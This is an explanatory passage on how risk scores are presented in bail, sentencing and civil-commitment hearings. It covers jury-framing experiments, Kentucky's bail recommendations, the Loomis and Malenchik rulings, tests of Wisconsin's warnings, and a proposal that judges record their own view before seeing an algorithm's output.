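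6. **"Even if the DNA is the defendant's, the test cannot show when or how it got there."** The jury has to decide whether there could be an innocent explanation, such as an earlier visit.

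## Presenting a risk score at bail, sentencing and commitment hearings

Unlike a DNA match, which concerns a past event, a risk score concerns what a person may do next, so no alibi or witness can show at the hearing that it is wrong. Jurors also often arrive with strong beliefs about how many offenders reoffend. How the expert or agency words the score therefore matters a great deal. It also matters whether anyone adds a recommendation, because a recommendation can change a judge's decision without changing the judge's view of the risk.

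### Where juries and judges hear predictions of danger

In the United States, judges make most decisions that depend on whether someone will be dangerous, but juries make some of the most serious ones. Twenty states and the federal government have laws for confining "sexually violent predators" after they have served their prison sentences. Washington State passed the first such law in 1990 after public anger over attacks on children (Scurich and Krauss, 2013, *The Effect of Adjusted Actuarial Risk Assessment on Mock-Jurors' Decisions*).

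*'He seems odd'* (2021), an experiment with mock jurors, puts the number of people confined under civil commitment laws for sex offenders at about 6,500. Jurors usually decide these cases. The state has to show that the person has a history of sexual offending, has a mental abnormality or personality disorder, has difficulty controlling his behaviour, and is likely to offend again as a result. The parties mostly dispute the last point.

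Texas juries make a similar prediction when prosecutors seek the death penalty. After convicting someone of capital murder, jurors must decide whether there is "a probability" that the person would commit violent crimes and remain a threat to society. A death sentence requires a unanimous yes, but the statute doesn't specify how high the probability must be. In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), a Texas case, the U.S. Supreme Court let psychiatrists predict that a man would be dangerous although they had never examined him. Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability* explains that the court reasoned that if untrained jurors had to make the prediction, professionals could make it too, though it did not think such experts were especially good at predicting violence.

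Judges see risk scores mostly at bail and sentencing. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a Utah trial in which judges made the first bail decision online. They read the charges, a police affidavit and the results of any criminal record search they chose to run. In randomly selected cases, they also saw the Public Safety Assessment. *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024) describes the report a judge received in a similar trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The report contained separate scores for missing court, a new crime and a new violent crime, along with the nine facts the scores were based on and an overall recommendation.

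American courts normally keep risk information from the jury until after a guilty verdict, because it has no bearing on whether the defendant committed the crime. Belgian and Dutch courts do not. *Justice at Risk* (De Beuf, van Es and colleagues, 2025) tested whether risk information affects verdicts. In the study, 604 students and 75 other Belgians read an assault case with ambiguous evidence that described the defendant as low risk, described him as high risk or gave no risk information. The information did not change the rate of guilty verdicts. However, participants who read "low risk" found the defendant's denial more believable, and people who believed the denial were more likely to acquit. The American rule seems a sensible precaution, but it does not cover plea negotiations, where lawyers sometimes have the score before anyone has decided on guilt.

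### The same score in different words

Experts in commitment trials often use the Static-99R, a checklist of ten facts about a man convicted of a sexual offence, such as his age at release and his earlier convictions. Suppose he scores 6. The figures below come from wordings that one research team tested, and the right-hand column gives a plausible reaction to each.

| What the expert reports | What a listener may conclude |
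|---|---|
| "He is in the high-risk group." | He will probably do it again. |
| "Police arrested 31.2% of men with this score for another sexual offence within five years." | There is nearly a one in three chance. |
| "Police did not arrest 68.8% of men with this score for another sexual offence within five years." | He will probably cause no trouble. |
| "Men with this score reoffend at 2.91 times the rate of the typical sexual offender." | He is far worse than other sexual offenders. |
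| "I recommend that the court commit him." | The expert has already worked out the answer. |

The second and third rows contain the same information. Scurich and John (2011), in *The Effect of Framing Actuarial Risk Probabilities on Involuntary Civil Commitment Decisions*, compared such wordings for mentally disordered people who might be violent. According to Scurich and Krauss's summary, people made different decisions about confinement when they read a 24% chance of violence than when they read a 76% chance of no violence. An expert can avoid favouring either side by giving both figures, as in "about 31 in 100 did, and about 69 in 100 did not".

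Even writing the same risk as "20 out of 100" instead of "20%" can change a decision. *Communicating Violence Risk* describes an experiment in which clinicians kept a patient in hospital more often when the risk of violence was given as "20 out of 100 patients" than as "20% likely". One explanation is that people find it easier to picture 20 violent patients than a percentage.

A relative risk is the hardest to use because it leaves out the typical rate that it multiplies. *‘He seems odd’* cites studies that found sexual reoffending rates of 5% to 15%. A risk 2.91 times the typical rate is about 15% if the typical rate is 5%, and about 44% if it is 15%. A juror who believes that most sexual offenders reoffend will reach a much higher figure than either.

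The label creates a different problem in a commitment trial, because "high risk" sounds close to "likely to reoffend", which is the legal test. Scurich and Krauss suggest that this resemblance may be why judges prefer labels to percentages. But most men with a score of 6 had no such arrest within five years. Whether a 31% chance makes someone "likely" to reoffend is a legal question, and the label can make it seem already settled.

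### What the percentage leaves open

A percentage needs a stated time span. The Static-99R figures above cover five years, whereas the legal test often has no end date. A bail judge has the opposite problem, because a score that predicts crime over two years covers much longer than the few months a defendant may wait for trial. When researchers asked former jurors to predict violence over a period the expert had not covered, the jurors greatly overestimated it in every format, according to Palo Alto University.

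Whoever presents the score should also describe plainly the outcome it predicts. Arrests are an imperfect measure of offending, because police miss some offenders and arrest some innocent people. Kentucky's former bail tool combined missed court dates and new arrests in a single prediction of "misconduct". The Public Safety Assessment's separate scores are more useful, because a judge might order text message reminders for a forgetful defendant, but reminders would not protect a witness in danger.

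Experts can choose which group of past offenders to compare a man with, and the choice affects the percentage risk they report. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes a survey of 109 experts who evaluate people for commitment. Those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour reporting methods that conveyed the lowest risk, such as using rates from routine samples of offenders. Either side's expert may have a good reason for the choice, but jurors should also hear the rates from the other samples.

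The percentage is an estimate. If it came from 100 men, the usual 95% margin of error around 31% would run from about 22% to 40%. With 1,000 men, it would run from about 28% to 34%. These ranges describe the group's rate. Some researchers argue that the margin for one individual is so wide that the estimate is almost meaningless, but Scurich and Krauss note that others dispute the mathematics. An expert can give the range for the group and add that the man may differ from the group in ways the checklist does not record.

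### Labels, percentages and what jurors already believe

Palo Alto University's *Juror Ratings of Risk Appear Dependent Upon Communication Format in Static-99R Reports* summarises an experiment by Varela, Boccaccini and colleagues (2014). They gave 211 people who had reported for jury duty a tutorial on the Static-99R and a description of an offender with a score of either 1 or 6. Participants saw the score expressed as a label, a relative risk or a percentage. For a score of 1, these were "low risk", three-quarters of the typical offender's reoffending rate, and a 9.4% reoffending rate within five years. Participants then rated how likely the man was to reoffend, how dangerous he was and whether he needed the strictest supervision.

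Only participants who saw labels rated the high-scoring man as clearly riskier. Those who saw percentages gave the two men nearly identical ratings, although his 31.2% was more than three times the other man's 9.4%. "High risk" also produced substantially higher ratings than "31.2%", by about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

Participants' existing beliefs may explain this. Nearly all of them thought the offender would probably reoffend within five years, whatever they had read. Those who read about a low score tended to call the result unimportant and hard to understand. People who think most sexual offenders reoffend may find 9.4% and 31.2% equally difficult to believe.

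Krauss, Cook and Klapatch (2018), in *Risk assessment communication difficulties*, tested four levels of risk in a simulated commitment hearing. Participants voted for commitment more often at higher risk levels when the expert used labels, but not when the expert used numbers. Even with four levels, participants seemed to sort people into just "low" and "high".

On this evidence, labels seem better for telling a high score from a low one, but that is different from estimating the risk correctly. Palo Alto University also reports an experiment by Batastini and colleagues (2019), in which 155 former criminal trial jurors heard an expert describe a defendant's risk of violence in one of six ways. Participants overestimated the risk most when they heard only "medium risk" or only a list of recommended treatment and supervision. Adding a percentage brought their estimates closer to the expert's,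 but a bar chart and a medical example made no further difference. The format did not affect their choices about sentencing or release, perhaps because the crime was so serious.

*‘He seems odd’* shows more clearly how far a score can shift people's estimates. The 427 mock jurors first estimated, on average, that 66% of people convicted of a sexual offence would commit another. They then read about a convicted rapist. Some read that he was a bank manager who volunteered at a homeless shelter, and others that he was a janitor whose neighbour called him "odd". These details do not predict reoffending, but the average estimate was 41% for the bank manager and 55% for the janitor.

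Participants then saw his Static-99R result, which included a score of 2, the label "medium risk" and a five-year reoffending rate of 7.0% to 8.8%. The average estimate fell to 23% for the bank manager and 28% for the janitor, and the difference between them was no longer statistically significant. The score therefore reduced the influence of irrelevant details, but the estimates were still about three times the reported rate. Some of that gap may be reasonable, because participants may have been thinking about a period longer than five years or including crimes that police never discover. A minority with very high estimates also pulled the average up.

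A witness could sensibly start by telling jurors how often people convicted of such offences generally reoffend, then give the label and the percentage together. No format is likely to suit everyone. *Same Score, Different Audience, Different Message*, which adapted the Varela experiment, found that perceptions of risk also depended on the reader's personality.

### When the expert overrides the checklist

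Experts can also predict danger from their own experience, which psychologists call clinical judgment. Scurich and Krauss cite a review of 118 studies that found it less accurate than statistical tools for predicting sexual, violent and other reoffending. Yet *Determining dangerousness in sexually violent predator evaluations* (Lieberman, Krauss and colleagues, 2007) reports that in earlier research on death penalty sentencing, clinical testimony influenced jurors more than statistical testimony did. According to a research abstract on Grantome, a grants database, the usual adversarial procedures did not remove this preference.

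Krauss and others found the same preference in 2012 with people from a real jury pool, who watched a video of a simulated commitment trial. But *'He seems odd'* points out that the expert who had used statistical tools mentioned using them without reporting the risk estimates they gave. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about how jurors would treat a clearly stated percentage.

Scurich and Krauss tested what happens when an expert reports a checklist result and then agrees or disagrees with it. Their 362 mock jurors read a case based on a Minnesota appeal. A man was finishing a ten-year sentence for molesting his daughter and stepdaughter, and the state wanted to keep him confined. The expert gave no reason for agreeing or disagreeing and relied on the same facts as the checklist. The table shows how many participants voted to commit the man:

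| Expert's own opinion | No checklist result | Checklist: low risk | Checklist: high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 78% | 100% |
| Low risk | 76% | 59% | 88% |
| High risk | 87% | 85% | 92% |

When the checklist indicated low risk, an expert who disagreed raised the commitment rate from 59% to 85%. When it indicated high risk, an expert who disagreed lowered the rate only from 92% to 88%, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants who voted to commit the man also rated the assessment much more acceptable when it indicated high risk, although the method was the same. Overall, clinical opinions had no more effect than checklist results.

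The 89% in the first cell is the most worrying figure. These participants had heard no assessment, and the judge's instructions required proof beyond a reasonable doubt, yet nearly all of them voted for commitment because of the man's past crimes. With so many already in favour, the experiment could hardly detect whether a high score would add votes. The results do suggest that jurors may resist a low score more than they defer to a high one.

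In a study of 100 cases that Scurich and Krauss cite, clinicians adjusted nearly a third of the checklist scores, and the adjustments made the predictions less accurate. An expert who changes a checklist score should therefore report the original score and give a reason for the change.

### How scores affect estimates and sentences

A risk score can influence people even when it is wrong. In one experiment, online participants assessed 40 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, with a COMPAS score beside each profile. Some participants saw scores that had been lowered by three points, and others saw scores that had been raised by three, within the limits of the scale. Those who saw the lowered scores rated the defendants' risk at 3.9 out of 10 on average, while those who saw the raised scores rated it at 6.0. On average, the difference between the two groups' ratings was about 57% of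 the difference between the scores they saw.

The researchers called this anchoring, but participants may also have adjusted their estimates deliberately because they trusted the tool, which would be reasonable if they believed the score was accurate. An earlier experiment by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) separates the two explanations more clearly. Legal professionals threw a pair of loaded dice before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who threw a low number chose five months on average, and those who threw a high number chose eight. They had no reason to treat the dice as evidence about the shoplifter, so the difference points to anchoring rather than trust. A judge who wants an independent view of the risk has good reason to form one before looking at the score.

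Risk information can also change how judges interpret the rest of a case. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, gave 340 judges with sentencing experience a written drug case. The defendant was either a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of school or a computer technician with a degree. Some judges also received risk assessment information, which was identical for the two men. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice decision making* gives the probabilities of a jail or prison sentence:

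| | Poor defendant | Affluent defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Without risk information | 45.8% | 59.5% |
| With risk information | 61.2% | 44.4% |

Judges were more lenient towards the poor defendant without the risk information, but more lenient towards the affluent one with it. Skeem and colleagues think the information shifted judges' attention from blame to danger. Poverty can make a past crime seem more excusable but a future crime seem more likely.

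The experiment did not test that explanation directly, and the researchers chose a borderline case in which such influences would be easiest to see. The effect might be smaller in a real courtroom, where a judge has more information and meets the defendant. Still, the result is a reason not to evaluate a tool only by whether it gives rich and poor defendants the same score, since judges may interpret that score differently. The report could state whether the score already accounts for employment and education, so that a judge does not count them twice.

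### How Kentucky's recommendations changed bail

Courts tend to introduce risk scores and recommendations together, so most reports on risk tools mix up the effects of the two. Kentucky introduced them separately, which allowed Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, to estimate the effect of the recommendation alone.

Kentucky's tool gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points. Scores up to 5 were "low" risk, scores from 6 to 13 were "moderate", and scores from 14 up were "high". A court officer phoned the judge, described the case and could mention the risk level but not the points. The judge then decided within a few minutes. In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money (Albright calls this "lenient bail"). Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as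 "flight risk". The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the tool calculated scores the same way as before.

Albright examined about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, leaving out offences for which the same law had told police to stop making arrests. She first compared low-risk and moderate-risk cases with high-risk cases, before and after the law. The share of low-risk and moderate-risk cases given lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31%, an increase of about 50%. There was no similar rise among high-risk cases.

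Part of this rise might have come from something other than the recommendation. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. Albright therefore looked at defendants close to the boundaries between levels. Those with 13 and 14 points were similar, but after the law only those with 13 had a recommendation for lenient bail. Those with 5 and 6 points had different labels but always the same recommendation, or none. The table shows how much more often defendants just below each boundary received lenient bail, in percentage points:

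| Boundary | Before the law | After the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high (13 and 14 points) | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Low and moderate (5 and 6 points) | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

Before the law, there was no recommendation, so the 6.5-point gap then reflected the difference in labels and the fact that defendants who scored 14 points were more likely to have a felony conviction. Subtracting that gap from 12.7 leaves 6.2 points, which include the effect of the recommendation and any effect of judges having only just started using the labels.

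The lower boundary helps to measure that second effect. The label made a difference of 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it. The ratio of these figures suggests that judges were already using the labels in about 80% of cases before the law. At the upper boundary, the label's full effect could then be at most 6.5/0.80, or about 8.1 points. The 20% of cases in which judges newly used it would account for at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points, so the recommendation itself added between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Only 16% of defendants with a score of 14 received lenient bail, so this was an increase of roughly 30% to 40% for people near the boundary.

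As a further check, Albright looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges had little need for a tool to identify these people as low risk, yet the rate of lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

The range of 30% to 40% is less precise than it looks, because Albright had less than three months of data from before the law and the range does not account for sampling error in the underlying figures. But the separate comparisons all show effects in the same direction, and better prediction does not easily explain the result for people with no risk factors.

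### Blame, obedience and convenience

Albright suggests that the recommendation made judges less afraid of blame. In her model, a judge sets money bail when:

chance of misconduct after release × cost of blame > chance of detention × cost of detaining someone

Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct, and the judge counts being blamed for it as a loss of 10 units. The expected loss from releasing the defendant without money bail is 2. Money bail has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, which the judge counts as a loss of 3 units, so its expected loss is 1.5 and the judge sets money bail. If a recommendation lets the judge share the blame with the legislature, the loss from blame might fall to 7 units. The expected loss from release is then 1.4, so the judge releases the defendant without money bail, although the risk of misconduct is still 20%.

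Some evidence fits this account. Judges in New York often said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal after a man given low bail went on to kill, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. Albright cites research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang that found judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. But none of this shows why Kentucky's judges changed their decisions.

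The main rival explanation Albright tests is that the recommendation simply informed judges about risk. Her results are strong evidence against this, but may not rule it out. Judges knew when a defendant was "moderate" risk but not what percentage that meant, so they might have learned from a recommendation to release that the risk was lower than they had assumed. This is much less plausible for defendants with no risk factors.

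Albright's tests do not separate fear of blame from respect for the law. Kentucky's recommendation came from the legislature, and some judges may have followed it because they thought they should. Others may have followed it for convenience, since agreeing took no explanation and the calls were short. Either motive would produce the same rise in lenient bail as fear of blame. In the abstract of her paper on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright writes more broadly that recommendations may change "the cost of certain decisions", which fits the evidence better than blame alone.

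A better test would vary how exposed judges are to blame. If judges follow recommendations mainly to avoid blame, a recommendation should have more effect shortly before a judge's re-election and less effect when the public cannot see it. If they follow recommendations out of respect for the law, neither the timing of the election nor the recommendation's visibility should change its effect.

### Whether to add a recommendation

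The threshold for a recommendation is a value judgment, like the cut-off for a "high risk" label. In Kentucky, 90% of cases fell within the range for lenient bail, but judges had been granting it in only 32%. Albright calculates that to match what judges were already doing, the state would have had to recommend lenient bail only for scores below 4 instead of below 14, which would not have changed the predictions.

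Judges can also follow a recommendation that is wrong. Albright cites a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of cases in which someone had miscalculated the sentence recommended by sentencing guidelines. Recommendations that were too high or too low still affected the sentences that judges imposed.

If the report is meant to inform the judge, it should leave out the recommendation. It could include a sentence such as "Of 100 people with this score, about 15 missed a court date and 8 were arrested again before trial" (these figures are invented), and then list the facts that went into the score. If a legislature wants judges to release more people, a recommendation is a legitimate way to encourage that, and the Kentucky results suggest it can work even when judges remain free to disagree. The report should then print the recommendation separately, labeled as the legislature's policy and with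 the threshold beside it, so that nobody mistakes it for a finding about the defendant.

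## Warnings, jury instructions and the order of judging

Kentucky influenced bail decisions by telling judges what to do with a risk score. Wisconsin's highest court took a milder approach to sentencing, letting judges see risk scores but requiring a list of warnings with each score.

### The sentencing of Eric Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report, which gives the judge background on an offender, came with a COMPAS assessment that scored his risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending, each on a scale of one to ten. All three scores were high.

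The presentence report also cautioned against using risk scores to decide how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor still asked the judge to use them in choosing the sentence. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, then ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and "the risk assessment tools". The two sentences totaled eleven years, six in confinement and five under supervision.

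Loomis made three arguments that using the score violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), in an opinion by Justice Ann Walsh Bradley.

One of Loomis's arguments was that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and could not check a score whose formula was a trade secret. Bradley answered that he could check the 21 questions and answers in the COMPAS report, including an entry for 12 previous arrests, and could argue that the result was wrong. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that the court never addressed the fact that he could not see how much each answer counted. If he had actually been arrested 11 times, he could have corrected the entry but would not have known whether the correction changed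 his score.

Loomis also argued that using COMPAS violated his right to an individual sentence because its scores describe groups. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledged that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing on supervision would score medium or high for violence even without a violent offence. Bradley agreed that letting the score decide the sentence would be a constitutional problem, but she thought it gave the judge a fuller picture when used as one factor among several.

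His last argument concerned gender, and the two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used it. The court held that using gender made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender.

### What the court allowed and what it required

Under *Loomis*, a Wisconsin judge may consider a COMPAS score when deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether an offender can live safely under supervision, and what conditions to impose. The score may not determine whether the offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether supervision would be safe. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. According to *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025), the ruling binds all of Wisconsin's trial courts and mid-level appeal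 courts.

Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must list these limits and give five warnings:

- The company has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores use group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
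- COMPAS compares offenders with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
- The developers intended COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Bradley expected the list to change as new research came in. A Wisconsin validation study, for instance, would replace part of the fourth warning.

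The warnings give a judge reasons to doubt a score but almost no help in deciding how much to doubt it. A judge who wants to discount an 8 out of 10 can't tell from them whether to treat it as a 7 or a 4.

The limits are also hard to apply. A judge may use a low score to keep someone out of prison, but may not use a score to decide whether someone goes there. For a borderline offender these are the same decision, because if a low score would have led to probation, then a high score has led to prison.

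Loomis's own case shows that requiring judges to give independent reasons can reveal little about whether a score influenced them. At a later hearing, the judge said that without COMPAS "the sentence would have been exactly the same". The Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that the score had received little or no weight. A judge whom the score had influenced could sincerely have said the same thing, though the statement may be true, since Loomis had a long record and the judge believed the prosecution's account of the shooting. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that by relying on judges' discretion, the court eased its own concerns about risk scores without reducing the harm they can do.

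Two justices agreed with the result but wanted clearer rules. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that a judge may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. The distinction makes sense, but only the judge can know which has happened. Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. She also complained that the lawyers on both sides had few answers when the justices asked how COMPAS worked, and that the court had turned down the manufacturer's offer to file a brief. If the state's highest court couldn't find out how the tool worked, a trial judge with a list of warnings probably won't either.

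### Indiana's rule without warnings

Indiana's Supreme Court had considered a similar question six years earlier. Anthony Malenchik, aged 20, had pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. He was rated "high risk" after scoring 41 on the LSI-R, a questionnaire about an offender's record, work, family, friends, drug use and attitudes. The judge mentioned the score twice and sentenced him to six years, with two suspended.

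In *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), Justice Dickson held for a unanimous court that offender assessment scores may inform a judge's decision but not replace it. A score is neither an aggravating circumstance, which would justify a harsher sentence, nor a mitigating one. It may affect how an offender serves a sentence, including the conditions of probation, but not the sentence's total length.

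The rule applies to low scores too. *J.S. v. State* (2010), a summary by the Indiana Office of Court Services, describes a case decided the same day. A defendant convicted of child molesting complained that the trial judge had not treated a relatively low score as a reason for leniency. Under *Malenchik*, judges cannot do that. But the court also allowed judges to use scores when deciding whether to suspend part of a sentence, so a score can still affect how long someone spends in prison.

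Dickson required no warnings and trusted trial judges to give the tools appropriate weight. He also saw no problem with a score reflecting facts already in other evidence, which overlooks the danger of counting the same convictions twice. Defence lawyers did not receive the scoring sheets before the hearing, but the court thought it was enough that they could see and dispute the results. However, the LSI-R includes subjective ratings, such as the "need for improvement" in some part of the offender's life, and a lawyer who can't see the sheet doesn't know which ratings to dispute.

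Wisconsin therefore gives defendants more protection on paper, but its effect in practice depends largely on whether the warnings change judges' decisions.

### Testing the Wisconsin warnings

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, tested the warnings on 878 Americans who had jury experience but no legal training. The participants made bail decisions in fifty past cases with the help of a machine's prediction. The researchers knew whether each defendant had reoffended within two years.

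The warnings changed participants' estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend, and how confident they were. They did not change decisions about bail, and participants did not get better at identifying the people who reoffended. The researchers then tried several variations:

| Variation | Effect on bail decisions |
|---|---|
| Warnings in plainer language | Essentially none |
| Plainer warnings plus information about the machine's low accuracy | Essentially none |
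| No decision before seeing the prediction | Essentially none |
| More cases involving violent crime | Essentially none |
| Feedback and a reward for being right | Small and only weakly significant |
| Feedback, a reward and strong graphical warnings | Participants followed the advice less, especially when it was closer to the truth |

The last result is the most troubling because the warning made people reject good advice and keep bad advice.

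A warning can change someone's estimate of risk without changing their decision. Someone who would detain only defendants with a risk above 50% would release a man at 40%, and would still release him if a warning lowered the estimate to 30%. Participants may therefore have taken the warnings seriously and still had no reason to decide differently.

Participants in the 2021 experiment may also have been paying little attention to the machine. *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019) found that machine advice had only a small effect in a similar task. Participants made a prediction, saw the machine's, learned that it was right 68% of the time, and seldom changed their minds. If people hardly follow a machine, a warning cannot reduce its influence much. The 2021 experiment is therefore good evidence that the warnings do not improve decisions, but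 weaker evidence about a judge who does defer to the score. It also concerned bail, whereas the Wisconsin court wrote its warnings for judges passing sentence.

A smaller experiment suggests the same thing. Before the experiment with altered COMPAS scores, the same researchers tested the warning about minority offenders with 75 people in each group. Participants predicted correctly 54.2% of the time without a score, 51.0% with a score, and 53.5% with a score and the warning. These differences could all be due to chance.

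Research in medicine is somewhat more hopeful. In one set of experiments, emphasising an AI system's risk of error instead of its accuracy made people less likely to follow its wrong suggestions. A general warning also helped somewhat, though people with the AI's support still made more errors than people without it. Perhaps warnings work better when people can check an output against evidence in front of them. Someone predicting a stranger's behaviour over the next two years has much less evidence to check.

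Training can also help, according to the Goddard review of automation bias. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use AI, including courts, to make sure their staff understand its risks and limits (Gültekin-Várkonyi, 2025, *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems*). A judge who sees hundreds of scores a year can use such training, but most jurors serve for only a few days.

### Seeing the evidence before the machine's answer

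A court could change when people see the output instead of telling them to be careful. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested this in two online experiments about judging guilt (*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, 2024). They modelled the task on RisCanvi, a tool for assessing prisoners in Catalonia. An official sees the tool's rating first and then confirms or modifies it.

In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases, one each of homicide, threats and trespassing. For each case they read seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. An invented AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

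Half the participants saw the AI's rating first, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own judgment on a separate screen. The others gave their own judgment before they saw the AI's rating and confirmed or modified it. Everyone could choose a high, medium or low probability of guilt. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the witness statements.

The second experiment had 260 Spanish speakers from several countries and nine cases, three of them with a wrong AI rating. The researchers left out ambiguous statements to make the right answer obvious. The table shows how many people were correct when the AI was wrong:

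| | Saw the AI first | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: own judgment, AI not on screen | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Experiment 1: confirming or modifying the AI's rating | 34.2% | 43.2% |
| Experiment 2: confirming or modifying, correct in all three cases | 29.5% | 31.3% |

People who had not yet seen the wrong rating had an error rate of about 34%, compared with 63% for those who had. In the second experiment, participants judged guilt on a scale from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, those who judged first put guilt at 18 on average, and those who had already seen the wrong rating put it at 28. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 for those who judged first and 71 for those who had already seen the rating.

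But the advantage mostly disappeared once the first group saw the AI's rating. In the first experiment, 49 of the 74 people who judged first were correct before seeing the rating, and 32 were correct afterwards. The differences between the groups in the lower two rows could be due to chance.

Only 10 of those 74 people ended up agreeing with the AI's wrong rating, while 32 chose "medium". The AI seems to have made those 32 unsure of evidence they had read correctly. That kind of doubt could matter a good deal in a criminal trial, because a juror who is no longer sure of guilt has to acquit.

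There are several possible reasons why order matters. People who see the AI's rating first may anchor on it. Someone who has seen "high probability of guilt" may also read an ambiguous statement as incriminating. Having to give their own answer first makes people work through the evidence, which they can skip if they only need to press "confirm". Agudo and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

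Other experiments have found a more lasting benefit. In one by Green and Chen, participants predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Predictions were most accurate when people judged first, then saw the algorithm's prediction and could update their own, a result Noti and Chen (2022) also report in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*. In an experiment by Buçinca and others on the ingredients of meals, people who judged first did better when the AI was wrong, though they still followed some of its mistakes.

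The design of the last step may explain part of the disagreement. Agudo and colleagues asked people to confirm or modify the AI's rating, which made the machine's answer the default even for those who had already given their own. A court could instead ask judges whether they want to change their first view. Nobody has shown that this would protect the final decision, but it would remove one pressure to accept the machine's answer.

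### A procedure for judges

The experiments support having judges form a view before they see a score, mainly because it preserves a record of what they thought without it. A bail or sentencing court could proceed as follows:

1. **Record a provisional view.** The judge reads the file without the score and notes a rough estimate of the risk, the main reasons for it and a likely decision. This requires the probation office to send the score separately. Loomis's was attached to his presentence report.
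2. **Look at the output.** The judge sees the score, how often people with that score did what the tool predicts, and the facts that went into it. The lawyers can then argue about it.
3. **State what changed and why.** The judge notes any new estimate and what led to it. If nothing changed, the judge notes that too.
4. **Give reasons either way.** The judge explains a decision that follows the output as well as one that departs from it.

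Suppose a judge puts a defendant's chance of missing court at 20% and plans to release him with text message reminders. The algorithm's report then shows that 30 of every 100 people with his score missed a court date. It also lists two court dates he missed last year that were not in the file. The judge checks them with the clerk, raises the estimate to 30% and adds a weekly phone call to the conditions. An appeal court could see what the score contributed.

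The score could be useful even if the list contains only facts the judge already knew. The judge may know about an old missed court date but not how much that usually matters, and a tool based on thousands of cases may give a better estimate. The judge could therefore reasonably move some of the way towards the score, as long as the judge doesn't treat the missed date as new evidence.

If judges must give reasons even when they agree with the machine, a busy judge can't avoid explaining a decision by following it, as Kentucky's judges could. Abrahamson's proposal in *Loomis* would have applied whenever a judge considered a score. The provisional note adds evidence from before the judge saw the output. There was no such evidence in *Loomis* when the judge said that the sentence would have been the same without the score.

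### What the procedure costs

The most obvious drawback is the time this takes. Even a two-line note would lengthen a bail call as short as Kentucky's. Courts might reserve the full procedure for sentencing and for bail decisions that could lead to detention.

People can also anchor on their own first view. A judge who has written down "20%" may look for reasons to stand by it, particularly if others will read the note. This matters when the tool is more accurate. In the experiment with 75 people per group, COMPAS was right about 65% of the defendants, while participants who had no score were right about 54.2%. Someone who always kept to a first judgment would not benefit from the tool's greater accuracy. The note could therefore give a range instead of a single figure and name something that would change the judge's mind.

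Seeing a correct output early can help too. In the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues, 63.2% of people who saw the AI first gave correct judgments in both cases where it was right, compared with 35.1% of those who had not yet seen it. The difference was not significant in the second experiment, which had clearer cases and a finer scale.

Provisional notes can also expose judges to blame. A note that reads "low risk, release" will look terrible if the judge then follows a high score by releasing the defendant on strict conditions and the defendant hurts someone. Judges who expect this may write cautious notes, which would defeat the purpose. A court could keep the notes confidential unless someone appeals, but the defence would then have less chance to challenge the reasoning at the hearing.

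A requirement to give reasons can become a formality, because a judge can paste "I have considered the score together with all other factors" into every decision. The requirement would have little effect unless appeal courts sent such decisions back.

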